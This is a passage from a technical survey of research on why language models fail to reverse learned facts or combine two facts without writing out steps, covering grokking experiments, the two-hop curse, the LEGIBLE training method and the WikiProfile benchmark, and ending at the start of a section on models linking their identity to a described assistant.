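These figures describe models that have long been superseded. In May 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 and Llama-3 still failed on selected questions of each kind, and in October they found the same for GPT-4o and the largest Llama-3.1, with 405 billion parameters. They report, without giving scores, that the counterexamples also hold for Gemini 2.0 and for Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Individual failures show that the problem still exists, but not whether it has become rarer. The tests also don't let models write out steps before answering, as reasoning models normally do.

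### What very long training can do

The models that Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned learned the biographies first and the new task afterward. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on facts and a task at the same time, and continued training long after the models had fitted their data. They were looking for grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples early but starts to get new ones right only much later.

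The comparison task had 1,000 entities, each with 20 attributes such as age, and each attribute had 20 possible values. Training included every individual fact, but a tenth of the facts never appeared in the training comparisons. After long training, the model could compare these facts too, without writing out any steps.

The other task was composition, or chaining two facts. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", the model should conclude that Barack's wife was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, the unstated middle item that joins the facts. The dataset had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and training used 95 percent of these facts both individually and in combination.

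The model fitted its training data within about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations of facts was then at most 9.2 percent. After roughly fifty times as many steps, it was almost perfect on new combinations of facts it had seen in other combinations. For facts it had only seen individually, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. Larger models learned in fewer steps but ended with the same pattern, and increasing the number of entities did not change the pattern either.

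Wang and colleagues explain the slow change by how much the model has to store. N is the number of single facts that appear in combinations, and φ is the number of training combinations per single fact. Memorizing everything takes N + φN entries, or 8.2N when φ is 7.2. A model that works out the combinations needs at most 2N, one copy of the facts for each step of the chain. Training that favors small weights gradually moves the model toward the solution that stores less, and a higher φ speeds this up. At φ = 18, the model reached 96.7 percent on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data.

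The same account explains why comparison generalizes further than composition. The researchers traced how the model solved each task by replacing some of its internal activity and checking whether the answer changed. In a composition task, the lower layers find Michelle, and the upper layers then look up her birth year. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the second fact, which they get only if that fact was the second step of some combination in training. In a comparison task, the lower layers look up both facts side by side and the upper layers only compare the results, so one copy of each fact is enough.

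This diagnosis suggests that sharing weights between the upper and lower layers could help. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the model began to combine facts it had only seen separately, although it learned to do so much more slowly than it learned the other combinations.

Several differences between the experiments may explain why comparison succeeded while the results for majors were poor. Wang and colleagues used 20 values where Allen-Zhu and Li had 100, and they trained all the weights on facts and comparisons together, while Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned with a method that makes only limited changes to a finished model. Wang and colleagues' test was also easier in one respect. They held out individual facts, so a model that had never compared a certain person's age had usually compared her other attributes, whereas the people in Allen-Zhu and Li's test half had appeared in no training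 questions. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is not clear which matters most.

Long training can even give a model an advantage over one that has all the facts in its prompt. In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues withheld some entities' values, so the model had to infer how two of them compared from their comparisons with other entities. Their small transformer scored 99.3 percent. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with thousands of the facts in the prompt, scored at most 37.3 percent, where guessing would give 33.3. Gemini did worse when it wrote out its reasoning, mostly because it concluded that the answer could not be determined. The small transformer had trained extensively on this one set of facts and the others had not, so the result is weak evidence about the models' general ability, but it shows that training can organize stored facts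 well enough to answer questions that require a search.

It is less certain whether a model can, after grokking, use the same skill on facts it learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers with shared weights did not necessarily generalize to new facts as expected. On familiar kinds of combination, models followed the same internal path before and after grokking, which suggests that the long training mainly fits memorized facts into a structure that already exists. If so, a model would still need some of that training on a new fact before it could combine the fact with others.

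## Combining two facts learned separately

"In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question, because the answer depends on two facts. Suppose a model has learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing (all three names are invented). Hay is the bridge entity, which does not appear in the question. Answering the question uses each fact in the direction the model learned it, so the reversal curse does not apply.

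If a model can first write "Russ is married to Hay", it then only has to answer an ordinary forward question about where Hay was born. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both lookups in a single pass through its layers. It must turn "Russ's spouse" into a representation of Hay early enough for later layers to look up the birthplace, and in a form those layers can use. The fact about Hay's birthplace must also be available in those later layers. Studies from 2026 differ on which of these steps goes wrong.

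### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues measured this failure in the GPT-3 family in 2022, with questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics. They introduced the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong when it correctly answers a separate question about each fact. Larger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but the gap stayed about the same.

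Khandelwal and Pavlick tested newer models on 18 tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author or the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. Even when the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 could answer each part of a question separately, it failed on the whole question between 20 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the task. Knowing the parts of a task more often was not associated with combining them more often.

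The gap does shrink with size in newer model families. In OLMo 2 it fell from 74 percent at 1 billion parameters to 49 percent at 32 billion, much like the decline in Llama 3. It was 49 percent for GPT-4o and 41 percent for DeepSeek-V3, neither better than the largest Llama 3's 39 percent. With up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the gap was 31 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 18 percent for o4-mini. But these figures average only four tasks with 100 questions each. One task is arithmetic (add 100, then double) and another is the Spanish opposites task, so the trend for facts about the world could be different.

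A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to its intermediate layers to see which words they favor. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in those layers. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director usually did not appear. The model seemed to go straight from the film to the year, and it tended to skip the intermediate step on tasks where roughly the same shift leads from each question item's vector to its answer's vector. The logit lens can miss a representation that does not resemble an output word, though a second method gave similar results.

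### Two invented facts

To rule out direct associations of this kind, Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented both facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). Russ, Hay and Showing come from their dataset, which has 693 chains of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birth city. For 450 of the chains, the training set included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could practice combining facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and they tested the models on the two-hop questions. Each single fact and each version of a two-hop question appeared in thirty paraphrases, for a total of 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

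The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but scored at chance when they couldn't. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability the models gave to the right answer, which was about the same as for an answer taken from a different test question. Similarly, in reversals, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

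The failure is known as the two-hop curse, after the paper's original title. Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to fix it in Llama 3. One was to control where the model stored each fact, because if the model looks up the first fact in layer 20, it is too late to use a second fact stored in layer 10. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, but the model still failed. Wrong ordering could not fully explain the failure anyway, because if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance.

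The other attempt added a training term that rewarded the model for representing Hay's name at the end of the phrase "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this only for the people in its training questions, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve.

Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their data may have done too little to make the models learn the general skill. Each bridge entity appeared in only one combination, so the practice chains had one combination for every two single facts. The grokking experiments, in which small transformers did learn to combine facts after very long training, had several combinations for each single fact.

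### When models succeed

When both facts in a chain appeared in the same fine-tuning document, accuracy without written steps rose above zero, although unrelated text between the facts could lower it. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate the first and last names directly rather than combine the two facts. If Russ, Hay and Showing appear in that order in one document, next-token training directly makes Showing more probable after Russ.

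Llama 3 8B also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts among those of ten other chains. But two-hop questions can remain hard even with the facts in the prompt, whereas reversals become easy. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters statements such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the father of C", then asked for A's grandchild. The models answered correctly when the prompt had only this chain, but guessed between the two chains when it also had a second, unrelated one. A few steps of fine-tuning corrected this, so the models had the capacity to answer correctly.

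Allen-Zhu (2026), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar weakness in 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and linked each to another person born in the same year, so guessing would score 33.3 percent. Transformers scored about 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing. Other wordings and other kinds of two-hop question did not change the outcome.

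The most informative exception is a chain with one invented fact and one real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. The model already knew facts like who created Scala from pretraining, but it had no practice with two-hop questions. Over 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the new facts more than 99 percent of the time, correctly answered about 65 percent of questions about the real items, and got about 20 percent of the two-hop questions right. If it had combined facts whenever it knew both, it would have scored close to 65 percent on the two-hop questions.

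Balesni and colleagues regard this as definitive evidence that language models can combine facts without writing out the steps. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran the same kind of test but also measured each model's score before it had learned anything about the fictional people. Llama 3 8B scored 8 percent before fine-tuning and 17 percent after, while Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 9 to 11 percent. Some answers are evidently easy to guess, so the ability to combine facts is smaller than the 20 percent figure suggests.

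Balesni and colleagues suspect that models fail to combine the two facts because the bridge entity has two roles. When the model learns about Russ, it learns to produce "Hay" as output, but to find Hay's birthplace it needs a representation of Hay that works as input. Wang and Sun proposed this mismatch between input and output vectors as a cause of the reversal curse. Chain of thought removes the mismatch because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back. A real second fact may help because a real entity such as Scala has appeared many times in both roles during pretraining, but Balesni and colleagues left the question open.

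### A new first fact and a new second fact

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used an eight-layer transformer to repeat the grokking experiments on composition, varying the two facts separately. Training included every fact on its own but only some of them in two-hop examples. In the table, "practiced" facts appeared in at least one two-hop example.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new combinations after long training |
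|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Perfect |
| Not practiced | Practiced | Rises late in training |
| Practiced | Not practiced | Near chance |
| Not practiced | Not practiced | Near chance |

A transformer can learn to use a new fact as the first step of a chain, but it fails when the second step is a fact it has never combined with another.

Zhang and colleagues traced this difference to how the model's layers represent the bridge entity, which the model had identified by layer 5. To test whether this representation was the same across facts, they replaced it with the representation of the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. Later it did not, and this change came at about the same time as the rise in accuracy. The first step therefore works once the model represents an entity the same way whichever fact led to it.

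The second step fails because training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look up facts. For a direct question about Hay's birthplace, the lower layers would already have found Showing by layer 5, and the upper layers would only have to turn it into an output word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the birthplace themselves, starting from a representation of Hay. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict the final activity from the activity at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

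They tested this diagnosis with two remedies. After the normal training, they trained only the upper layers on the unpracticed facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. Accuracy on the failed combinations improved substantially, although the model saw no new two-hop examples. They also made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so the model ran the same layers twice. The second pass could use whatever facts the first pass could, and the model generalized to all four kinds of question. Weight sharing had also helped in the earlier grokking experiments.

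But looping may not be enough in ordinary language-model training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that such controlled studies train the model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. On their invented corpus, a looped transformer and a standard one both failed almost every question whose bridge entity had not appeared in a two-hop example. They then designed looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as if it were a word in the input, which is similar to writing out the intermediate step. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When they were trained on every token, their accuracy rose and then fell, even though they still remembered both facts.

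The table also suggests why Balesni and colleagues had some success when one of the two facts was real. In that experiment, the first fact was invented and the second came from pretraining, where the model may have already combined it with other facts. In their fully invented test chains, the second fact was new and the models had never combined it with another.

### A word to say and an entity to read

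Shi studied the more favorable case, in which a model learns a new first fact and already knows the second. He fine-tuned models on false statements about real people and things, such as that gelato comes from Portugal. When asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered "Rome" rather than "Lisbon".

The main test has 213 questions like this one. Before fine-tuning, the models knew 86 to 91 percent of the second facts, and afterward they recalled 97 to 100 percent of the new facts. Even if they never missed both facts for the same question, they would know both for at least 0.97 + 0.86 − 1 = 83 percent of the questions. But they answered only about 30 percent of the two-hop questions correctly.

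A ceiling of 83 to 91 percent is too strict a standard, though, because the original models also had trouble combining the true facts learned in pretraining. The first column of this table gives their score on the same chains before any fact was changed. The last column gives the results of a method Shi calls LEGIBLE, which adds another term to the training loss.

| Model | Original facts | New first fact, ordinary fine-tuning | New first fact, LEGIBLE |
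|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

To find out where the second lookup gets its input, Shi took the activity at the end of a phrase such as "the country where gelato originated" and replaced it, one layer at a time, with the original model's activity for the country's name in a neutral sentence. In a preliminary test on other chains and with true facts, replacement in the early to middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent, but replacement in the late layers didn't help. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34 percent, so the replacement produced most of the same improvement. In a separate test, Shi cut off the model's access to the phrase from a given layer onward and found that Qwen2.5-7B keeps using the phrase until about layer 24 of 28.

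Fine-tuning on the new fact barely changes the phrase's representation in these layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activity at layer 24 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23 percent of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38 percent afterward. The model has learned to output "Portugal" when asked where gelato comes from, but in the layers that retrieve the capital, its representation of "the country where gelato originated" is still closer to Italy. Shi's summary is that fine-tuning stores the fact as a word to output, but the next step needs a representation of the entity as its input.

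Ordinary fine-tuning also made the models forget 17 to 35 percent of the unrelated facts they had known, so some failures could have come from losing the second fact. But when Shi inserted the original model's representation of the new entity into the fine-tuned models and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to about the level that the original models reached with their own facts. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from between 21 and 28 percent, depending on the training method, to about 54 percent. Inserting a representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. The fine-tuned models therefore still had most of the second facts but lacked a representation of the new entity that they could use to retrieve them.

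LEGIBLE trains the model to produce that bridge. Its loss is

L = L_LM + w (L_read + L_keep), where L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on the new fact. In L_read, h is the model's activity after a phrase that describes gelato's country of origin, measured at the layer where the second lookup finishes reading. The target e is the original model's activity at the same layer when it reads "Portugal" in "This is about Portugal". L_keep penalizes changes in this activity after the same kind of phrase about other foods or products, and w is the weight on the two added terms.

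The choice of target greatly affects the score. With everything else the same, the three smaller models scored 22 to 23 percent when Shi used the vector for producing the word "Portugal" as the target, and 25 to 27 percent when Shi used the vector for the word as input. Balesni and colleagues used both kinds of target in their unsuccessful training term, which may explain part of their failure. On the test with fictional people and real entities, LEGIBLE scored 49 percent with Llama-3-8B and 41 percent with Qwen2.5-7B. Both models could answer about two thirds of the questions when the prompt named the real entity.

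The scoring is generous. Each question came in two forms, and the model got credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in a short output to either form, even after the name of the bridge entity. Under a stricter rule that rejected such outputs, ordinary fine-tuning scored 11 to 21 percent with the three smaller models, the original facts 30 to 37 percent, and LEGIBLE 45 to 53 percent, the same order as under the generous rule.

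LEGIBLE scores higher than the original models do with their own facts, which suggests that pretraining also stores many facts in a form that is hard to combine. To test this, Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite true facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew. On chains whose two facts the model could recall separately, accuracy rose from 75 to 89 percent. It also rose when the second fact was of a kind that the rewriting had not covered. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered accuracy to 57 percent. The initial 75 percent is far above GPT-4o's 7.6 percent in the test designed to exclude shortcuts, but the questions are very different. In many of Shi's examples the bridge entity is a country, and countries appear constantly in pretraining data.

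Someone has to specify each fact and its relation for the method to work, as with the remedies for the reversal curse that supply the reverse direction one fact at a time. The method also makes models get other facts wrong. After learning one changed fact, the three smaller models gave wrong answers to 34 to 54 percent of the questions about the same relation that they had previously answered correctly for other subjects. With ordinary fine-tuning, the figure was higher, at 58 to 74 percent.

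### How the two diagnoses fit together

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers find the bridge entity correctly but the second lookup fails, while Shi concludes that the bridge is wrong and the second lookup is intact. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the studies explain failures in different facts. The small transformers failed when the second fact was unpracticed, while Shi's models failed when the first fact was new and the second came from pretraining. The small transformers could eventually handle a new first fact too, but only after very long training had made their representations of each entity consistent. A short round of fine-tuning apparently does not do this.

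Shi also tested chains in which the changed fact came last, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 81 to 89 percent. These scores don't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, because each model had learned only one new fact, and its answer was also the answer to the test question. A model could therefore score well just by becoming more likely to give that answer to any similar question. Fine-tuning also spoiled many facts about other subjects, which suggests that this happened.

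AlphaEdit is an editing method that writes a fact into the early layers and ties it to the name of its subject. It offers a cleaner test because it left at least 93 percent of those other facts intact. When AlphaEdit changed only the second fact, whose subject the question never names, the models correctly answered 6 to 12 percent of the two-hop questions. When it changed only the first fact, they correctly answered 30 to 58 percent. Zhang and colleagues would predict this pattern, because by the time the model has found the bridge entity, it can no longer retrieve a fact stored only in the early layers.

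Both problems probably apply when the two facts are invented. LEGIBLE cannot be applied directly there, because its target is the original model's representation of an entity it already knows, and the original model has no such representation of Hay.

### Whether larger models do better

For real facts, the failure depends on model size. Press and colleagues found that the gap stayed flat across sizes of GPT-3, but larger Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models combined a greater share of the facts they knew, although the gains tapered off. Balesni and colleagues also saw signs that the gap was shrinking among frontier models on questions about real entities, but they caution that larger models may simply have memorized more of the answers from their pretraining data.

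Larger models did no better when both facts were invented. GPT-4o scored at chance, as did the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* also found chance-level accuracy at every model size. Size helps a little when one fact is new and the other is old. After ordinary fine-tuning, Shi measured 30 percent accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 38 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version. But accuracy on the original facts also rose, from 54 to 61 percent, so learning the fact through fine-tuning still lowered accuracy by 24 points in the smaller model and 23 in the larger one.

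Two sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend, and nobody has applied Shi's diagnosis to a model larger than 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o, the most capable model in the test with two invented facts, dates from 2024. Newer models may combine facts from pretraining much more often, but a higher score on real facts would not show that they can combine two newly learned facts.

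## What larger models and reasoning before answering recover

Most controlled tests of the reversal curse used small models or models from 2024 or earlier. Calderon and colleagues asked newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about real facts in both directions, with and without reasoning before answering.

### Ten questions about each fact

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, draws on the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. According to one page, the Scottish band Love and Money was founded by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band comes first in the passage, so a forward question asks for the bassist and a reverse question asks for the band.

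Each fact has ten questions. Two test encoding. One gives the passage up to Paterson's name and has the model continue it, and the other follows the same passage with a direct question. Four test recall without the passage, two forward and two reverse. In each direction, one question is worded much like Wikipedia and the other is more conversational. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

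Many reverse questions have several right answers. For example, more than one film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the reverse question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director. A model with access to Google Search looked for other valid answers, and the researchers dropped a fact if any question about it failed a check. These filters and a manual review cut 5,000 candidate facts to 2,150.

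Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, collecting about 4.5 million answers. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 have no built-in thinking, so the researchers prompted them to write a chain of thought. A model passed a question if it answered correctly more than half the time. A fact counted as recalled if the model passed all four recall questions, and as encoded if it passed either encoding question. Both encoding questions run forward, from the band to Paterson, so they don't test whether the model has stored a link from Paterson to the band.

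### Larger models store more and recall more of it

The first three columns of numbers are percentages of all the facts the researchers could grade. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Share of encoded facts recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 24% |
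| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 47% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 69% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 75% |
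| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 74% |

The paper gives two slightly different ranges for the share of facts that its strongest models encode but cannot recall without thinking, 25 to 33 percent in the introduction and 26 to 34 percent in the results. The second matches the table, which lists 26 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 34 percent for GPT-5. Counting partly correct answers differently moves these numbers by a point or two, so the difference between the ranges is unimportant.

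Larger Gemma models store more facts and also recall a larger share of what they store. Among encoded facts, the share recalled without thinking rises from 6 percent at 1 billion parameters to 47 percent at 27 billion. The improvement may be greater than it looks, because the additional facts that the larger models store are probably harder ones. Calderon and colleagues nonetheless conclude that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily recall better. The facts that a model encodes but cannot recall without thinking do grow from 13.5 percent of all facts to about 40 percent over the same range of sizes, but the smallest model has stored very little that it could fail to recall.

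The commercial models show a similar difference between small and large versions, except in the Gemini 3 family, where Flash and Pro score about the same. GPT-5.2 encoded and recalled fewer facts than the older GPT-5. With thinking turned off, both recalled fewer facts than GPT-4.1. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to think before answering, so turning that off may put it at a disadvantage.

Models have much more trouble recalling facts from rarely visited pages, even though they have stored nearly all of them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded facts from the most-visited pages but only 63.3 percent from the least-visited. Rewording the question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. The models still have trouble when a question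 reverses the direction of a fact, even though they can cope with new phrasing.

### The gap between forward and reverse questions

Without reasoning before answering, GPT-5 correctly answered forward questions about 82.9 percent of its encoded facts and reverse questions about 74 percent. A fact counted only if the model got both wordings of the question right. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is neither the largest nor the newest, so it isn't evidence that size removes the gap.

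The 9-point difference understates the number of failures. GPT-5 could answer all four questions about roughly 65 percent of its encoded facts. This implies that it could answer forward but not in reverse for about 18 percent, and in reverse but not forward for about 9 percent. It therefore failed to reverse about 22 percent of the facts it could produce forward. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 in the celebrity test was 67 percent, but that test asked about obscure parents and used a different scoring rule, so the difference between the two figures does not measure progress.

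The last column of the table also gives a minimum for reverse accuracy, since a model that answers all four questions correctly has answered the reverse ones. Gemma 3 27B answered the reverse questions correctly for at least 47 percent of its encoded facts, and Gemini 3 Pro for at least 74 percent. These minimums are far above the near-zero scores on invented facts that models had read in only one order.

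The study shows that the gap persists in large models, but it does not establish whether the gap grows or shrinks with size. Only the Gemma models form a clean series of sizes, and the smallest recalls so little that any gap must be small. A wider gap in a larger model could therefore mean only that it had begun to answer forward questions.

### Recognizing an answer without producing it

In the multiple-choice versions, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

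This inference is too strong, because a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer in the prompt. The options for the question about Paterson are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can recall who founded each band and choose the one that matches. Each step uses a fact in the direction the passage states it, so a model with no link from Paterson to his band could still get the question right. It can also rule out Friends Again, because the question says the other founders had left that band.

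*Delving into the Reversal Curse* tested whether models could recognize facts whose order in training was known. The researchers fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented celebrities, then asked them open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models, in percent. Guessing would score 25 on multiple choice.

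| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The open questions reproduce the reversal curse. Their score is the share of the right answer's words that appear in the response, so a few points can come from common words. For name-first facts, the models could choose the right name from four options even though they almost never produced it. In the last row, the models could produce the right name from the description but did no better than guessing when choosing it from four options. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* reports the same pattern for a model with 70 billion parameters.

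The order in training affected the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, which it should not have done if they had formed a two-way association or merely noticed that a name and a description occurred together. The researchers propose that models begin with names when they answer questions about people. To test this, they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. When the question gave a description and the options were names, the models still started with a name 82 to 97 percent of the time for name-first facts and 71 to 89 percent for description-first facts. The original chat models did so 91 to 98 percent of the time on questions about real celebrities.

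This habit helps with name-first facts, because the model was trained to go from the name to the description. With description-first facts, it makes the model work against the direction of its training, even though the question contains the description that would have led straight to the answer. One model was trained on the statement that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given his name and three others as options, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work and chose Pendleton.

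The steps a model writes out may not match what it does when it answers at once, but accuracy with the written steps followed a similar pattern. The researchers also tried several changes to training, which hardly reduced the harm from this bias. They suggest that the bias may come from how people arrange information in sentences, but they did not test this.

The name bias could also explain why the gap disappears on WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions. Wikipedia passages usually start with the subject of the page, and the options of a reverse question are such subjects, so a model that starts from the options is recalling the fact in the forward direction. The results therefore don't show that the models have stored the reverse link. Even a model that can produce a fact in both directions may have stored each direction separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues found for models trained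 to fill in hidden words.

When Calderon and colleagues report a recall failure, the model may thus have a link from Paterson to his band that the question fails to activate, or it may have only the link from the band to Paterson. Their encoding questions can't distinguish the two. The difference matters to developers because better prompting might be enough in the first case, while the second calls for more training on the reverse direction or a way to reach the answer through forward facts.

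### What thinking adds

Thinking before answering let models trained to do so recall about 42 to 64 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The two Gemini 2.5 models were at the low end and GPT-5 was at the high end. Prompting models to reason step by step helped less, recovering about 34 percent of such facts for each of the two GPT-4.1 models. In the Gemma family, it recovered 4 percent at 1 billion parameters and 21 percent at 27 billion, so the benefit of writing out steps may depend on model size.

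On GPT-5's encoded facts, thinking raised accuracy by 12 points on forward questions and 19 points on reverse questions, which narrowed the gap between the directions from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions also had more failures to recover. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed on about 17 percent of the facts forward and 26 percent in reverse, and the gains amount to 70 and 73 percent of those failures. A 70 percent recovery in both directions would have cut the gap to less than 3 points, so the narrower gap doesn't show that thinking is especially good at reversal.

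Thinking repairs a smaller share of failures on rare facts than on common ones. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on facts from the least-visited pages and by 11.3 points on facts from the most-visited, but it repaired only 55 percent of the failures in the first group, compared with 73 percent in the second.

A model that has only the forward link could still list candidates before answering and check each one, as in the multiple-choice test. For the question about Paterson, it might go through Scottish bands of the 1980s. This works only if the list includes the right band.

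Calderon and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy, but not whether models propose and check candidates in this way. The closest evidence is models' tendency to start from names, reported in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, but there the question supplied the candidates. GPT-5's recovery rates don't settle this. Checking candidates would explain a gain on reverse questions, but thinking helped about as much, in proportion, on forward questions, where a model that had the fact should not need to search backward for it.

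A broader explanation, which covers both directions, is that a model that writes down related details gives itself a context more like the passage where it learned the fact. In an example from the paper, a model that cannot produce the name of the club where Oasis played their first show may first recall the band's early days in Manchester, and those words make the name easier to produce. The encoding questions help in the same way by supplying the original passage.

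The researchers considered two other explanations. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by luck, but that usually wouldn't make more than half of them correct, as the rule requires. Or the model might infer the answer from other facts. The researchers doubt this because thinking rescued only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that a model had not encoded (a figure caption gives 5 to 15 percent), far fewer than among encoded facts. They concede that this evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The sample is also small, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts.

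### Why a right answer is no proof of inversion

WikiProfile defines "reverse" relative to the order of one Wikipedia passage, but other texts may state the same fact in the opposite order. An article about Bobby Paterson, for example, would probably mention him before the band. In the controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures (2026)*, training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

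So GPT-5's 74 percent on reverse questions doesn't measure its ability to invert facts, because nobody knows how many of those answers, if any, came from inversion. Text that states facts in both orders could also explain why GPT-5 answered in reverse but not forward for about 9 percent of its facts, and why reverse recall suffers less in these tests than in the experiments on invented people. Popular facts are more likely to appear in both orders, which might also account for part of the difference between popular and rare pages.

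Extra clues in the questions cause a similar problem. The reverse question about *There's Still Tomorrow* names the director, Paola Cortellesi, so a model might identify the film from her name without using the link between the film and the festival.

The choice of facts may also exaggerate the gap between forward and reverse questions, because the researchers selected facts that each model could complete in the forward direction. When they repeated the analysis on all the facts, encoded or not, reverse questions were still substantially harder and thinking still narrowed the gap, so the selection did not create either result.

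Measuring inversion itself would require teaching a frontier model new facts in a single order and then testing it in reverse, with thinking on and off. Jeon and colleagues did part of this, but only with a small Qwen-3.5 model, which almost always failed. The newest models in WikiProfile are GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3 models. GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5, so the successors of these models won't necessarily do better.

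## From a model's identity to a described assistant's behavior

A model trained on text about the fictitious chatbot Pangolin may have to connect a cue, the name Pangolin and the described behavior before it behaves that way. The cue can be something in the prompt, such as the company that makes Pangolin, or the model's own identity. If the model learns these connections from training text, it can fail to use them for the same reasons that it fails to name the director of a film.

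### The links that each prompt requires

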